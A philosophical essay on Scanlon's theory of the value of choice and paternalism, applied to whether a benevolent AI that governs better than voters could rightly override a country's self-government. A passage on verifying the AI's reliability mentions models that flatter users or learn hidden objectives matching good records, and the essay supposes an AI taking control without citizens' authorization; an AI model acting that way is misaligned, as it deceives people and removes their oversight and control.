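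Seat-belt laws plausibly meet all four conditions. Crashes can kill or cripple people, drivers are bad at keeping rare dangers in mind on an ordinary trip, few people express anything important by leaving the belt off, and almost anybody can forget to buckle up. A ban on climbing dangerous mountains meets the first condition at least as well. But climbers may have thought harder about the danger than the legislators, and for many of them the climb expresses what they most care about. The ban would also single them out as people who can't judge what their own lives are worth.

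According to Scanlon, paternalism gets its bad name from cases in which people disagree about how serious the loss or how foolish the choice is. The people a law restricts may think they merely value different things from the majority, and resent being branded as less than fully competent. He thought that some laws people call paternalistic, such as those on wages and working hours, do not warrant this resentment. Whether people have any reason to resent a law depends on the reasons for it and on the reasons they actually have to value the freedom they would lose. For example, a minimum wage law takes away the freedom to agree to work for less, which people may have no reason to value.

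The conditions are a rough guide, because Scanlon did not say how to weigh them when they conflict. It is unclear, for example, whether preventing a very serious loss would justify a restriction that deprives people of a good deal of representative value. He also had in mind laws about what individuals do with their own lives, not decisions that citizens make for one another by voting.

### Whether choice can be traded for welfare

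So far, these are only a person's reasons for wanting a choice. On Scanlon's theory, they acquire moral force when people use them as grounds for rejecting a principle or an institution. He thought that people may reasonably demand the ability to shape their lives and obligations by choosing under reasonably favorable conditions. People are therefore likely to have grounds for rejecting institutions that deny them opportunities to do so "when they could easily be provided".

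Scanlon's example is a society without large economic inequalities that needs many of its workers to do overtime. It offers a bonus just large enough to attract the number of volunteers it needs. Workers who prefer the extra money to the leisure work longer, and the rest go home. He says the scheme would be very difficult to justify if the extra work did not depend on people's choices.

Giving workers this choice requires very little sacrifice. The harder cases are those in which leaving a decision to people means giving up a lot, a problem Scanlon raised himself. If having a choice is one good among others, it is unclear why society shouldn't sacrifice it whenever doing so would bring enough efficiency or security. Yet many people feel that at least some choices should not be traded for such gains. Scanlon offered three defenses of this view.

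One defense is that the value of choice differs from other parts of a person's welfare. Choice isn't valuable only as a means to other things, and the demand to let people choose doesn't follow from a general duty to look after their welfare. The two demands can even conflict, as they do when a paternalistic law makes people safer. This seems right, but it doesn't show that people can't reasonably trade some choice for other goods. Health and friendship are also different goods, and people sensibly give up some of one for some of the other. If the defense is right, though, a rise in income or safety doesn't automatically make up for lost choice, so anyone who proposes the exchange has to count that loss separately.

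Another defense follows the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* that liberty has priority over other social goods. Scanlon suggests that people assessing institutions would reasonably place a particularly high value on having certain kinds of outcome depend on their choices. If this argument worked, it would protect choice more than the other defenses do. But he states it in a single sentence, without saying which outcomes he means or how high the value would be, and even a particularly high value could be outweighed.

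The last defense, which he calls more pragmatic, is that choice seems special partly because people usually consider it when other conditions for a fair outcome are already met. By the time somebody decides whether to take a job, for example, laws, safeguards and a range of alternatives are in place. The decision is the last thing needed to make the outcome fair, so people notice it and overlook the rest. This may explain why people feel that choice counts for more than other goods, but it gives no reason to trust the feeling. It suggests that good background conditions deserve some of the credit people give to choice.

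Scanlon thought the defenses were most convincing in cases like overtime work, where people want to shape their own lives and the choice has positive value for them. They are weaker where people want a choice only to avoid something bad, such as punishment, since they would rather not face that danger at all. Together, the defenses make a good case for treating control over one's life as an important good that welfare doesn't simply replace, but they leave open whether a large enough gain in welfare could outweigh it.

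Scanlon gives a further reason to resist a government that considers only welfare. The reason arises in a debate over whether to judge institutions by how satisfied people are or by whether they have fair opportunities and resources. Rawls preferred the second standard and expected citizens to adjust their ambitions to what they could fairly expect. Under that standard, someone with expensive tastes has no claim to extra resources. Scanlon thinks people give up that claim in exchange for greater security against interference. Where people disagree sharply about what is worth wanting, a government that must raise everybody's level of satisfaction has an incentive to change what they want. People have reason to form their own preferences under favorable conditions, and so to keep the government from actively shaping them.

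### Having a choice and making one

Many people would instead say that choices matter morally because each person has authority over certain things and can give it up only by an act of will. Scanlon calls this the will-based view. It holds that people have a basic moral power to make outcomes legitimate by consenting to them or giving up a right, and that coercion and ignorance undermine consent because a person acting under them hasn't really willed the result.

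He tests this view with an example. Someone rushing to meet a deadline has to install a software update and clicks "Agree" without reading the terms. Afterwards, they wonder whether they have promised half of their lifetime income to Bill Gates. On the will-based view they have not, because they never intended to.

But intention is not always necessary. Suppose a gym is closing and notifies its members that it will give away anything left in the lockers after April 1. Scanlon plans to pick up his shoes and tennis racquet, and then forgets. The owners may give them away even though he never decided to part with them, because they gave him the choice, whether or not he used it. A waiver at a climbing wall can also bind a man who didn't read it carefully because he was trying to impress a woman, as long as he should have understood what he was signing. The software user is still not bound, but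 for a different reason, which is that nobody clicking "Agree" on an update should reasonably have understood that it would give Bill Gates half their income.

Scanlon grants that in some cases, perhaps including marriage, only explicit and deliberate consent is enough. His reason is that when an unwanted result would be very serious, requiring such consent may be the only sufficient protection against it. So he can explain why consent matters without supposing that the will has a moral power of its own.

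If only an act of will could make an outcome legitimate, people's lack of consent would be enough to reject being ruled, however good the results. But on Scanlon's view, an objector has to explain the value of having the choice under the conditions in which people would have made it.

### Two people and a cloud of dust

The will-based view is closely related to what Scanlon calls the Forfeiture View, which holds that people who knowingly pass up an outcome can't complain about not having it. He discusses it using an invented case in which town officials must dig up hazardous waste and move it to a safer place. They put up fences and warn people to stay indoors. One man never hears the warnings, goes for his usual walk and damages his lungs. A woman who heard them climbs the fence out of curiosity and suffers the same harm.

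Scanlon's explanation for why he can complain and she can't is that she had the choice of avoiding the danger and he did not. It seems natural to say instead that she gave up her right to complain, but Scanlon supports his explanation with the case of another man, who heard the warning, forgot it, and was exercising in his yard when the trucks went by. If the officials did enough to protect and warn this man, he can't complain either, even though he never decided to take the risk.

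In *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, the philosopher Voorhoeve points out that the case of the forgetful man doesn't refute the Forfeiture View. Under that view, knowingly passing up an outcome is enough to lose one's complaint, but it need not be the only way to lose it. Voorhoeve instead rejects the view because it gives too little weight to protecting people from their own unwise choices. He also thinks Scanlon's account has a serious problem.

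To bring it out, he changes the story so that the officials must choose between two policies. Under the first, everybody in town gets a standard warning. It works for all but one person, Curious, whose interest it arouses. She visits the site and develops severe, incurable emphysema. Under the second, the officials spend more on each leaflet and sign to include vivid images of what the dust does to people. These persuade everyone who sees them, including Curious, but the officials can't afford to reach everyone. One person, Walker, never gets the warning and develops the same illness. Nobody knows beforehand who Curious and Walker will be.

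Voorhoeve assumes that most people would prefer the first policy, because Curious could have avoided the harm and Walker could not. In most of the surveys he cites, respondents likewise tend to give priority to reducing harms that people can't avoid by choosing well, though they will also spend a good deal on preventing avoidable ones.

Voorhoeve argues that Scanlon can't justify this preference. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon says that the reasons for wanting a choice in the waste case are purely instrumental, since nobody wants the opportunity to breathe dangerous dust for its own sake. But the warning had no instrumental value for Curious, because it was the reason she went. Scanlon answers in the book that people in general have reason to value such warnings, because warnings generally lead people to avoid harm. Voorhoeve replies that officials who already know how a population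 responds to different warnings have no excuse for ignoring that knowledge. Governments use this sort of knowledge when they put pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packages.

Voorhoeve proposes judging people's opportunities by what they could achieve with them, and giving an opportunity less value if the person who has it is strongly disposed to use it badly. Curious still had a valuable chance to stay healthy, which Walker lacked, so the first policy is better than the second. But if the officials could cover the waste, Walker would get only a week's cough, and Curious would stay at home because there would be nothing to see. Voorhoeve thinks the officials should then cover it, even though Walker's cough would be unavoidable and Curious's emphysema would have resulted from her own choice.

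Scanlon (2013), in *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, argued that Voorhoeve's example raises a problem about how contractualism deals with risk, rather than about the value of choice. He used a vaccine analogy, which Stemplowska later reported and criticized in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*. Suppose everyone gets a vaccine that works for 95% of people, and nobody can tell in advance for whom it will fail. Scanlon says this protects everyone, including those who later fall ill, because it lowered their risk. If instead a random 95% get a perfect vaccine and the rest get a placebo, those who got the placebo had no protection. By this analogy, a standard warning protected Curious, but the vivid warning did not protect Walker, because it never reached him.

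Stemplowska isn't convinced. Under both schemes, everybody starts with the same 95% chance of immunity. The comparison also omits that the warning itself led Curious to go to the site. She says a closer parallel would be a vaccine that always prevents the disease but drives 5% of those who take it to suicide. And officials can often predict who will ignore a warning. Warning those people is like pointing out a poisoned biscuit to a two-year-old and telling her not to eat it.

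Part of Scanlon's reply relies on a distinction between natural chances and chances that people introduce, as in the lottery for placebos. Chau (2024), in *Commentary on “Responsibility for Health and the Value of Choice”*, finds the distinction hard to grasp and notes that Scanlon called it controversial.

A better reply starts from two uses of the account that Olsaretti's *Scanlon on Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013) distinguishes. The account explains why people should have certain opportunities, and it explains why others may sometimes leave them to bear the bad consequences of how they use those opportunities. Voorhoeve's example is a problem for the second use, but it doesn't show that people lose nothing when someone takes a choice away from them. Voorhoeve also leaves representative and symbolic value out of his comparison, and says that a fuller account would include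 them.

Still, the criticism has some force against people who defend self-government by its general benefits. Suppose that voters reject a safety measure and someone dies as a result. The fact that people in general benefit from having a vote would not do much to answer that person's complaint. Like Curious, this person could object that having a vote did them no good, and unlike her, they may have used it wisely.

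### What people pay to keep a decision

People may keep a decision for themselves because they value making it, or because they expect to decide better than anyone else would. The economists Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed an experimental method for separating these motives. They found that a large majority of their subjects valued the right to decide beyond any benefit they expected from using it.

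In another experiment, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (*The Control Premium*, 2014) had participants choose between a bet that paid if they answered a quiz question correctly and one that paid if a partner answered a question correctly. They separately asked participants how likely they thought each bet was to pay. Given those beliefs, people who cared only about expected money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions, but participants did so in 64.9%. On average, participants were willing to give up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

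Overconfidence can't explain that difference, because the 56.4% already reflects how good the participants thought they were. It does help explain a different gap. In an earlier version of *The Control Premium*, participants were 20% more likely to choose control than people with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have been. Overconfidence accounted for some of that gap, but 34% of it could only come from a preference for control.

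*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* reviews other studies that found similar preferences. Neri and Rommeswinkel found that people prefer others not to affect their payoffs. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly affect the result.

These findings are relevant to normalized value, the standard weight a kind of choice has in moral argument. They make it hard to dismiss the wish for control as peculiar to a few people, or as the result of a mistaken belief that one will do better. They also suggest that the wish has limits, since the average participant would give up control for a large enough gain.

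The experiments can't establish what the normalized value is, because they measure what people will pay, whereas Scanlon is concerned with what people have reason to want. Some participants may have paid for control out of pride or habit, and would think it foolish on reflection. Even if they would all pay again, it doesn't follow that other people must bear burdens to satisfy their preference. The stakes were also small compared with a person's income, let alone a person's life. And somebody who bets on their own quiz answer controls whether the bet pays off, while a voter has one vote among millions in a decision that binds everybody.

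## What that value is worth when an AI would choose better

In the prosperity version of the invented country, every citizen the AI overrules also becomes 20% richer. This is paternalism in the strict sense, because a defender can justify every override to a citizen by pointing to that citizen's own good.

Instrumental value falls most, because it depends partly on how reliable the other ways of deciding are. A voter may understand public finance as well as she ever did, yet her vote has lost its instrumental value because the AI now chooses better. In the prosperity version, leaving decisions to voters even costs each citizen the higher income they would have under the AI.

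People would still have an instrumental reason to make their wishes known, because an AI can't serve their good without knowing what they want. Elections are one way to find out. But the AI could treat the result as evidence and still decide otherwise, much as a doctor listens to a patient describe symptoms and then makes her own diagnosis. The AI's need for information is therefore a reason to hold votes but not to make them binding.

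### How people could know that the AI chooses better

A diner who lets his sophisticated friends order for him usually has good reason to trust them. He has eaten with them before, he tastes the food within the hour, and if he dislikes it he knows roughly what he would have ordered instead. Citizens would find it much harder to check the choices of an AI that governs them.

Suppose that over ten years the AI and the voters agree on 90 of 100 major decisions, and the AI turns out to be right in eight of the ten disagreements. Only those ten decisions can help us tell which of them chooses better. If the two were equally good, and so equally likely to be right whenever they disagreed, the AI would still be right in eight or more of the ten about one time in eighteen. Its record therefore supports taking its advice next year, but is weak evidence for giving it permanent control of a country.

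It is also hard to find out whether the AI or the voters were right. The AI's decision always takes effect, so nobody sees what the vote would have led to. The country could learn this by letting the vote stand in some randomly chosen disagreements, but it would lose the benefits of AI rule in those cases. It could also compare itself with self-governing neighbors, but they would differ from it in many other ways.

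Someone also has to judge the results by a standard that doesn't come from the AI. Independent statisticians can measure income, but it is harder to judge whether higher incomes were worth the longer commutes and emptier villages that came with them. The citizens' satisfaction would be weak evidence if the AI controlled what they read or helped shape what they want.

Even a long record of good decisions can mislead. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), researchers at universities and at AI companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, point out that a system can satisfy a growing list of constraints and still be subtly miscalibrated, for example by flattering its users. They add that even when developers specify the right objective, a model may learn a different one that merely correlates with it during training. An AI with a different objective could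 therefore have the same good record as one that aims at the citizens' good, and more years of that record under the same conditions would not tell the two apart. Evidence about how the AI reaches its decisions might, and researchers in interpretability, the study of what AI models do and why, are trying to provide it.

The test case leaves out these difficulties by stipulating that the AI is reliable and that everybody knows it, so objectors within the case can't appeal to the instrumental value of their votes. In a real country, that knowledge would depend on honest statistics, trials, access to the AI's workings and enough people able to interpret the results. But someone who feels strongly that the case is objectionable may be picturing citizens who have only heard that their ruler is benevolent, and such citizens have good reason to keep their votes.

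When people consider in advance whether to give up a choice, they can rely only on what they are able to find out. They might therefore have strong instrumental reasons to keep control even if an AI really is benevolent, because they couldn't distinguish it from one that isn't.

### Better laws that express nobody's judgment

Representative value doesn't depend on people choosing well, so it still matters when an AI would choose better. Suppose the citizens of the invented country vote to keep their small village schools open, knowing that this is expensive. The AI overrides them and closes the schools, and part of the 20% rise in incomes comes from the savings. By stipulation, people are better off. But the way their country educates its children no longer reflects what they think is worth paying for, and they can regret this while accepting that they are better off.

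Some public decisions express people's values much more than others. A law on inheritance or punishment reflects views about what parents owe their children or what wrongdoers deserve, while a standard for sewage pipes reflects little beyond a wish for clean water. A law also expresses little about voters who passed it only because they hadn't read it.

A defender of AI rule might answer that an AI could preserve representative value by following the citizens' own deeper judgment. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* draws a distinction that would help this case, although its examples come from medicine. Some paternalists override a person based on an outside standard, such as the values of their society. Others appeal to the person's own "true" or "ideal" self. Roughly, the true self is the values a person holds most deeply, and the ideal self is the judgments they would make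 with fuller imagination or greater consistency.

Ben-Moshe imagines Mr. R., a forty-two-year-old father of three who has broken his neck in a riding accident and will need a wheelchair and a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days after the accident, he asks the doctors to disconnect the ventilator. Two years earlier, while thinking about such an accident, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse his request can argue that she is protecting what he really values. Ben-Moshe thinks this kind of paternalism is easier to justify than paternalism that imposes other people's values.

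An AI could claim to enforce what the citizens have always cared about, or what they would think if they pictured the consequences vividly enough. The law might then match their judgment more closely than their vote did, but that isn't enough. *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, Begon's survey of the philosophical debate, cites Daniel Groll's example of a doctor who fears that an unconscious patient will refuse surgery and so operates before the patient wakes. The doctor acts paternalistically even if the patient would have agreed. Representative value, which lies in what a choice shows about the person making it, also depends on that person actually choosing. If a machine correctly predicted which anniversary present a husband would choose after a week of searching, and sent it to his wife before he had begun to look, she would get the same present, but it would not show that he had taken any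 trouble over it.

Ben-Moshe also asks whether people could recognize the authority of their true or ideal selves by deliberating. This raises a difficulty for defenders of AI rule. If deliberation could show the citizens that they really favor closing the schools, the AI could try to convince them and would have less need to override them, though it might still do so if the decision could not wait. If they could never come to see this, it is hard to believe that the decision is really theirs. The citizens also have no single deeper self for an AI to consult. Vera, who finds politics tedious, and Tomas, who has given thirty years to it, may differ as much in their considered views as in their votes, and the AI would have to judge how to combine those views.

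Laukkonen and colleagues make a related distinction for AI systems that try to help individual users live well. In consented guidance, users authorize a system to bring their actions into line with their own higher-order goals. In what they call technocratic imposition, someone else defines or enforces those goals on the users' behalf. On this view, an AI that knows people's goals still needs their authorization before its guidance counts as their own. The principle under test permits an AI to take control without that authorization.

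### Scanlon's conditions in the prosperity version

Scanlon thought that a paternalistic law is likely to seem justified if people who choose wrongly are likely to suffer a very serious loss. It is doubtful that the loss in the prosperity version is that serious. Under self-government, citizens go without a 20% rise in income and otherwise live as they do now. In a country where incomes grow by 2% a year, they would reach the higher level about nine years later. For most of them, this is far less serious than dying in a car crash. It could be serious for the poorest if they needed the extra income to heat their homes, and contractualists consider the loss to each individual rather than the average loss. But a self-governing country can also help its poorest citizens by taxing the others.

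Another condition is that having the choice is a poor safeguard against the loss. If the loss is the forgone income, this condition holds by assumption, because leaving decisions to the voters keeps incomes lower. But a vote also gives people some protection against any kind of misgovernment, including kinds that nobody has foreseen, whereas the freedom to leave a seat belt off protects drivers from hardly anything. The test case excludes those dangers by stipulation, but they would count heavily in any real case.

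The prosperity version fails the condition that people lose very little representative value. The AI has the final word indefinitely on law, the budget and public health, which cover almost everything that citizens might want their common life to express. Many single overrides would meet the condition, such as one that changed only a sewage standard. A seat belt law also leaves drivers every other way of showing what they value. Under AI rule, citizens keep their private liberties, which matter more to many people than politics does, but they can only express an opinion on public matters, and the AI decides whether it takes effect.

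The remaining condition is that the tendency to choose wrongly is widespread, so that the argument for the restriction doesn't treat any particular group as inferior. AI rule satisfies this better than human paternalism can. When some people overrule others for their own good, they treat their own judgment as better, as colonial officials did, and husbands who controlled their wives' property. An AI that governs better than any human overrules cabinet ministers, professors of economics and everyone else, so nobody has reason to think that it ranks their judgment below a neighbor's. An AI that overrules majorities also doesn't brand a minority as incompetent for having unusual values, which is what Scanlon thought people resented in paternalistic laws.

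This advantage depends on who else is subject to the AI. If the people who maintain it could switch it off, their judgment would still count when no one else's did. It also matters how many countries have AI rule. If only the invented country had it, its citizens might feel that the world considered them unfit to govern themselves. European empires often said this of the peoples they ruled, and in *On Liberty* Mill accepted despotism over peoples he called barbarians, provided it aimed at their improvement. If AI rule were universal, this humiliation might disappear, because nobody would expect any people to govern itself.

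Scanlon's conditions therefore give little support to AI rule in the prosperity version. The AI may insult nobody in particular, but it takes a great many decisions away from people in order to prevent a loss most of them could bear.

### Whether a ruler can demean everybody at once

Some would say that equal treatment doesn't remove the insult, because adults can be demeaned without being ranked below other people. Suppose a nursing home spoon-feeds every resident because this spills less soup. Residents who can hold a spoon have a complaint, and it doesn't answer them to say that everybody is fed the same way. If the home spoon-fed its staff as well, more people would have the same complaint.

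The treatment demeans these residents because they can do more than it assumes. The citizens of the invented country may govern fairly well, since the case assumes only that they govern worse than the AI. They might have thought their country well run if nobody had built the AI. Defenders who say that the AI's rule doesn't demean the citizens in this way, because its low estimate of them is accurate, are therefore assuming more than the case does.

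Scanlon argues that choice has symbolic value because being denied a choice can mark people as falling below an expected standard of competence. That standard is seldom as high as the ability of the best available performer. Adults are allowed to choose their own clothes, even though most would look better if a stylist chose for them. Taking a decision away from people because an AI would make it better treats them as incompetent when they are only less competent than the AI, and this could demean everyone at once.

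On the other hand, people don't always feel demeaned when a machine overrules them. Anti-lock brakes ease off in a skid even when the driver is pressing the pedal as hard as possible, for racing drivers and learners alike. Hardly anybody finds this humiliating, perhaps because people adjusted their idea of a competent driver once the brakes became common. Defenders of AI rule can say that people would adjust their idea of a competent citizen in the same way within a generation or so.

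The comparison with brakes works well for sewage standards but less well for schools or punishment. The driver has already decided to stop, and the brakes only help carry out that decision. But an AI with the final word on schools also decides what schools are for. Adults normally expect one another to have views about that, and some right to act on them, even if they know nothing about school budgets. So AI rule seems less insulting than rule by a human despot, but some insult probably remains. It remains mostly in decisions about ends, where people also lose the most in representative value.

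### When the low estimate is true

Several philosophers think that paternalism is wrong because it is disrespectful, but they disagree about what makes it disrespectful. Benevolent AI rule is a useful test of their accounts because here we assume that people really do choose worse than the AI that overrules them.

In Seana Shiffrin's influential 2000 account, as Begon summarizes it, A acts paternalistically toward B when A substitutes her judgment for B's because she assumes hers is better, and the matter concerns B's interests or something else legitimately within B's control. In one of Shiffrin's examples, which involves nobody's welfare, a conference participant interrupts a woman who is asking a question and asks it for her, believing he could put it more eloquently. Even if he is right, she still has a complaint because the question was hers to ask.

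On Shiffrin's account, then, what matters is whether the decision was B's to make, not whether the low estimate is true. The two sides in the dispute over AI rule disagree about whether public decisions are the citizens' to make. Objectors who say they are have assumed an entitlement, but Scanlon's test requires them to give reasons for it. Begon notes that Shiffrin doesn't explain how to determine which matters fall within a person's authority. If objectors could establish the entitlement in some other way, Shiffrin's account would explain why even proof that the AI would choose better could not answer their objection.

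According to Begon, Jonathan Quong (2011) considers an act paternalistic if it aims at someone's good and is motivated by a negative judgment about that person's ability to achieve it, assuming they have the relevant information. The judgment may be about the person's practical reasoning, willpower or management of emotions. It doesn't count if the person merely lacks information through no fault of their own.

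On this account it matters why the AI governs better. If citizens vote badly only because they lack facts that the AI has, overruling them need not involve a negative judgment, but the AI could tell them the facts instead. It has to overrule them mainly when they would still choose worse after hearing the facts, and then it does judge their reasoning to be deficient. The case is harder to classify when the relevant facts are too numerous for any human to take in, because someone who can't absorb ten million tax records isn't reasoning badly.

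Quong thinks paternalists treat others as inferior in status, because they respect other people's capacities less than their own. This argument is weaker when the paternalist is an AI. People mind when a neighbor claims to have better judgment because neighbors are supposed to be equals, but an AI isn't a fellow citizen.

Quong also objects that paternalism treats adults as if they lacked the ability to pursue their own good rationally. This objection is more serious, but it is weaker when people's abilities really are limited. Equal status has never required equal skill at making decisions, so an accurate view of people's limits need not deny their equal status. Begon describes a related objection from Peter de Marneffe and others, who point out that everybody reasons poorly some of the time and argue that people should object to paternalism only when it restricts particularly valuable liberties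 or undermines central capacities. If they are right, objectors to AI rule have to show that political control is valuable, not just that the AI thinks poorly of citizens. Quong claims only that paternalism is presumptively wrong, so large enough benefits could justify it.

Cornell argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* that a paternalistic action, whatever its motive, expresses the idea that the actor knows better than the person affected, and that this makes it wrong in the same way that an insult is wrong. Being right doesn't excuse the actor, since people can reasonably take offense at a stranger's remark about their weight even if it is accurate. But Cornell also thinks people should have some humility about their own judgment and not treat every correction as an insult. He is more concerned about actions that imply wholesale superiority or single out a group. AI rule doesn't single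 out a group, but it implies that the AI's judgment is permanently superior on every public matter.

Some laws improve on what people would do by themselves without implying that anybody chooses badly. Cornell's example is daylight saving time. Most workers can't move their working day forward alone, so the government helps them do it together. A defender of AI rule could explain bad budgets in a similar way. One vote hardly ever changes the result, so sensible people don't study public finance, and together they make worse decisions than any of them would make about their own affairs. Overruling them for this reason wouldn't imply that any of them is foolish, but it would imply that they can't govern themselves together, which somebody like Tomas might find just as insulting.

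Turner (2023), in *On the expressive theory of paternalism*, objects that Cornell's account makes too much depend on appearances. He imagines two governments that ban smoking in public places, both to protect non-smokers. One has a reputation for interfering in people's lives for their own good, and the other for leaving them alone. People will take only the first government's ban to mean that it knows better, so on Cornell's account only that ban is paternalistic, even though the motives and effects are identical. If the second government were actually acting for the smokers' good but managed to hide this, its ban would still not be paternalistic. Turner concludes that on this account governments could remove the objection to paternalism through manipulative public relations.

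An AI might present each override so tactfully that nobody took offense, but the citizens would still lose as much control as if it had been tactless. They would probably still have a complaint, and if so, insult can't be all that is wrong with overruling people. Turner prefers to explain the wrong of paternalism by its effect on people's autonomy.

### Deciding well and deciding for oneself

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz took a more favorable view of obedience. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that the normal way to justify authority over people is to show that they will comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For example, when two people ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute, the arbitrator should decide based on the reasons that apply to them, and they should then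 act on the decision without reopening the argument. An arbitrator would be pointless if each of them obeyed only when they agreed.

A benevolent AI seems close to ideal as an authority of this kind. It aims at the citizens' good, it knows better than they do how to achieve it, and they get the full benefit only if they do as it says. If a citizen asks why she should act on the AI's judgment instead of her own, Raz would answer that she will then do more of what she herself has reason to do.

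But Raz's authorities have limited powers. A government may have authority over most people about the safety of medicines, and none over a pharmacologist who knows more about them than its officials. An AI might know more than any pharmacologist, but it would have to establish its authority one subject at a time. Success in raising incomes wouldn't give it authority over punishment. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz added that people must be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they could follow the right one only by luck. An AI whose reliability nobody could check would therefore lack authority, even if it was reliable.

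Raz also made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Marriage is a plausible example, since a woman might reasonably think it more important to choose her own husband, even if an AI could find her a more suitable one. The exception applies to largely the same cases as representative value, but Raz treats it as a limit on authority, while Scanlon treats the value as one of a person's reasons to object.

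Some public decisions seem to belong under this exception. When a country decides how to commemorate a civil war, part of the purpose is for its people to come to terms with what happened, and they can't do that by accepting someone else's answer, however wise. For a sewage standard, all that matters is getting it right. Most of the decisions that would raise incomes by 20%, such as those on taxes, trade, housing and schools, probably lie in between. A bad decision would make people poorer, but they also have reason to want to make it themselves. It seems reasonable to let them if doing so delays the higher income by about nine years.

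However, it is unclear in what sense a voter decides for herself. She can choose a husband herself, with his agreement, but if she votes to keep the village schools open and loses, she has to live with the majority's decision. If Raz's exception protects only a person's own decisions, it never protected her on public matters, and it would count against majority rule as much as against AI rule. To use it against the AI alone, objectors have to argue that when citizens decide together, each is deciding for herself, even if she loses the vote.

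## What one person loses when a people loses control

Scanlon explained the value of choice with examples in which one person's choice settles the matter, such as a diner ordering a dish or a husband picking a present for his wife. But one citizen's vote to keep the village schools open will almost never decide whether they stay open. If a country's laws hardly depend on how any one citizen votes, it is unclear what that citizen loses when an AI takes control of the laws.

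Opponents of AI rule can't rely on the complaint that the people as a whole loses control, because contractualists count only complaints that individuals make on their own behalf. Some philosophers treat the citizens of a state as a group agent with a will of its own. Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, object that the group's will is then distinct from each citizen's, so it is mysterious how the group's autonomy could matter to any of them. They defend self-government, but they think its defenders must show what each citizen gets from it.

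### How little one vote controls

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 American presidential election. Using state forecasts based on the latest polls a week before the election, they multiplied the probability that a voter's state would be necessary for an Electoral College victory by the probability that the state would be tied if it were necessary. By their estimate, the average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. The chance was highest, at about 1 in 10 million, in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. For the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) put it at 1 in a million in the closest state and practically zero in states such as Oklahoma.

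A single vote is usually more likely to decide an election in a smaller country. The philosopher Toby Ord proved in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) that in a single-level election that isn't a foregone conclusion, this chance can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. He assumes only that the probability distribution over the vote share has a single peak.

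Suppose six million people vote in the invented country, and each has a 1 in 6 million chance of deciding any national vote. Someone who votes on four national questions a year for sixty years then has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of ever deciding one. If the right decision on some question is worth $50,000 to her, a year's income, her chance of deciding it is worth less than one cent. In the prosperity version, AI rule gives her an extra $10,000 a year. Even one cent overstates her loss, because the AI's decisions will usually serve her better than her own would.

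A voter has more control over local matters than national ones. If 600 people vote on their village school's future, each may have roughly a 1 in 600 chance of deciding it. AI rule takes that control away too, but most of the decisions that matter here are national.

Ord used his result to defend voting. A voter's chance of deciding an election falls as the number of citizens grows, but the number of people who benefit from a good outcome rises at the same rate. He concluded that the expected benefit of one vote, summed over everyone, is roughly what the better candidate is worth to an average citizen. Utilitarians can count that whole benefit, but contractualists can't count it as part of the voter's complaint, because almost all of it goes to other people, who by assumption do even better under the AI.

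Representative value seems to face the same difficulty. A present reflects a husband's thoughts about his wife because he chose it, but no single voter chooses a law. A vote can have symbolic value even if it will never decide anything, because a country can recognize a citizen as competent by giving her one. But that supports only a complaint about being insulted. To object to the loss of control itself, citizens need to identify something that each of them has under self-government even though none of them controls the outcome.

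### Sharing in the authorship of the laws

Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, distinguishes two interests that people have in their institutions: as "takers", they care what the institutions do for them, and as "makers", they care about deciding together how to order their common life. She used the distinction to explain what was wrong with even humane colonial rule, but any citizen can have both interests, and an AI could be benevolent while satisfying only the first.

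On Stilz's account, a state is not wholly separate from its members, who keep it going by obeying its laws, paying taxes, voting and cooperating with its officials. If most of them do this willingly, and the state protects their basic rights, they can regard it as their own creation. She contrasts such people with Albert Einstein, who reportedly compared his relationship with his government to that with a life insurance company. If an equally just state replaced his own, he would lose nothing he cared about. A citizen who values the shared project would object, much as Stilz would be upset if her university merged with another, even if her terms of employment stayed the same.

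Lovett and Zuehl describe what such a citizen would lose more exactly. They imagine that a reliable deity creates an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws, and that a country replaces its legislature with it. They grant that a society as unjust as ours would have weighty reasons to do this. But they think people would still lose something, and that it can't be equality, because the algorithm leaves everyone equally powerless. Their explanation is that people would no longer be authors of their political life. Applied to AI rule, the argument runs as follows:

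1. People have reason to want important parts of their lives to express their own intentions, and not merely to suit them.
2. The laws they live under are an important part of their lives.
3. An intention that a person shares with others is one of her own intentions.
4. Laws can express citizens' shared intentions if the citizens determine them, but not if an AI has the final word.
5. AI rule therefore takes from each citizen something she has reason to want.

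The third premise makes the loss personal. Lovett and Zuehl describe two people who intend to paint their house blue together. Each aims for them to do it together, and their plans fit, since one will paint the front and back and the other the sides. Each is also prepared to do her part only if she thinks the other will do hers. When the house is blue, it expresses an intention they share, and both are its authors.

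Lovett and Zuehl think millions of people can share an intention in the same way. They imagine Democrats in 1932 who wanted to create Social Security together, planned to vote for Franklin Roosevelt, and were willing to do so if enough others might too. If their shared intention led to Roosevelt's election and then to the Social Security law of 1935, they jointly authored that law.

Lovett and Zuehl argue that a citizen can be an author of a law even though she casts only one vote among millions. On their view, a vote for a winning candidate is one of the causes of the victory, even if the candidate would have won without it. She needs some causal influence on a law to be an author of it, but they say the degree of her authorship isn't proportional to that influence. It depends on how much influence the intention she shares with other citizens had, and this doesn't shrink when more people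 share it. If they are right, the estimates of one vote's chance of deciding an election don't measure what citizens lose under an AI.

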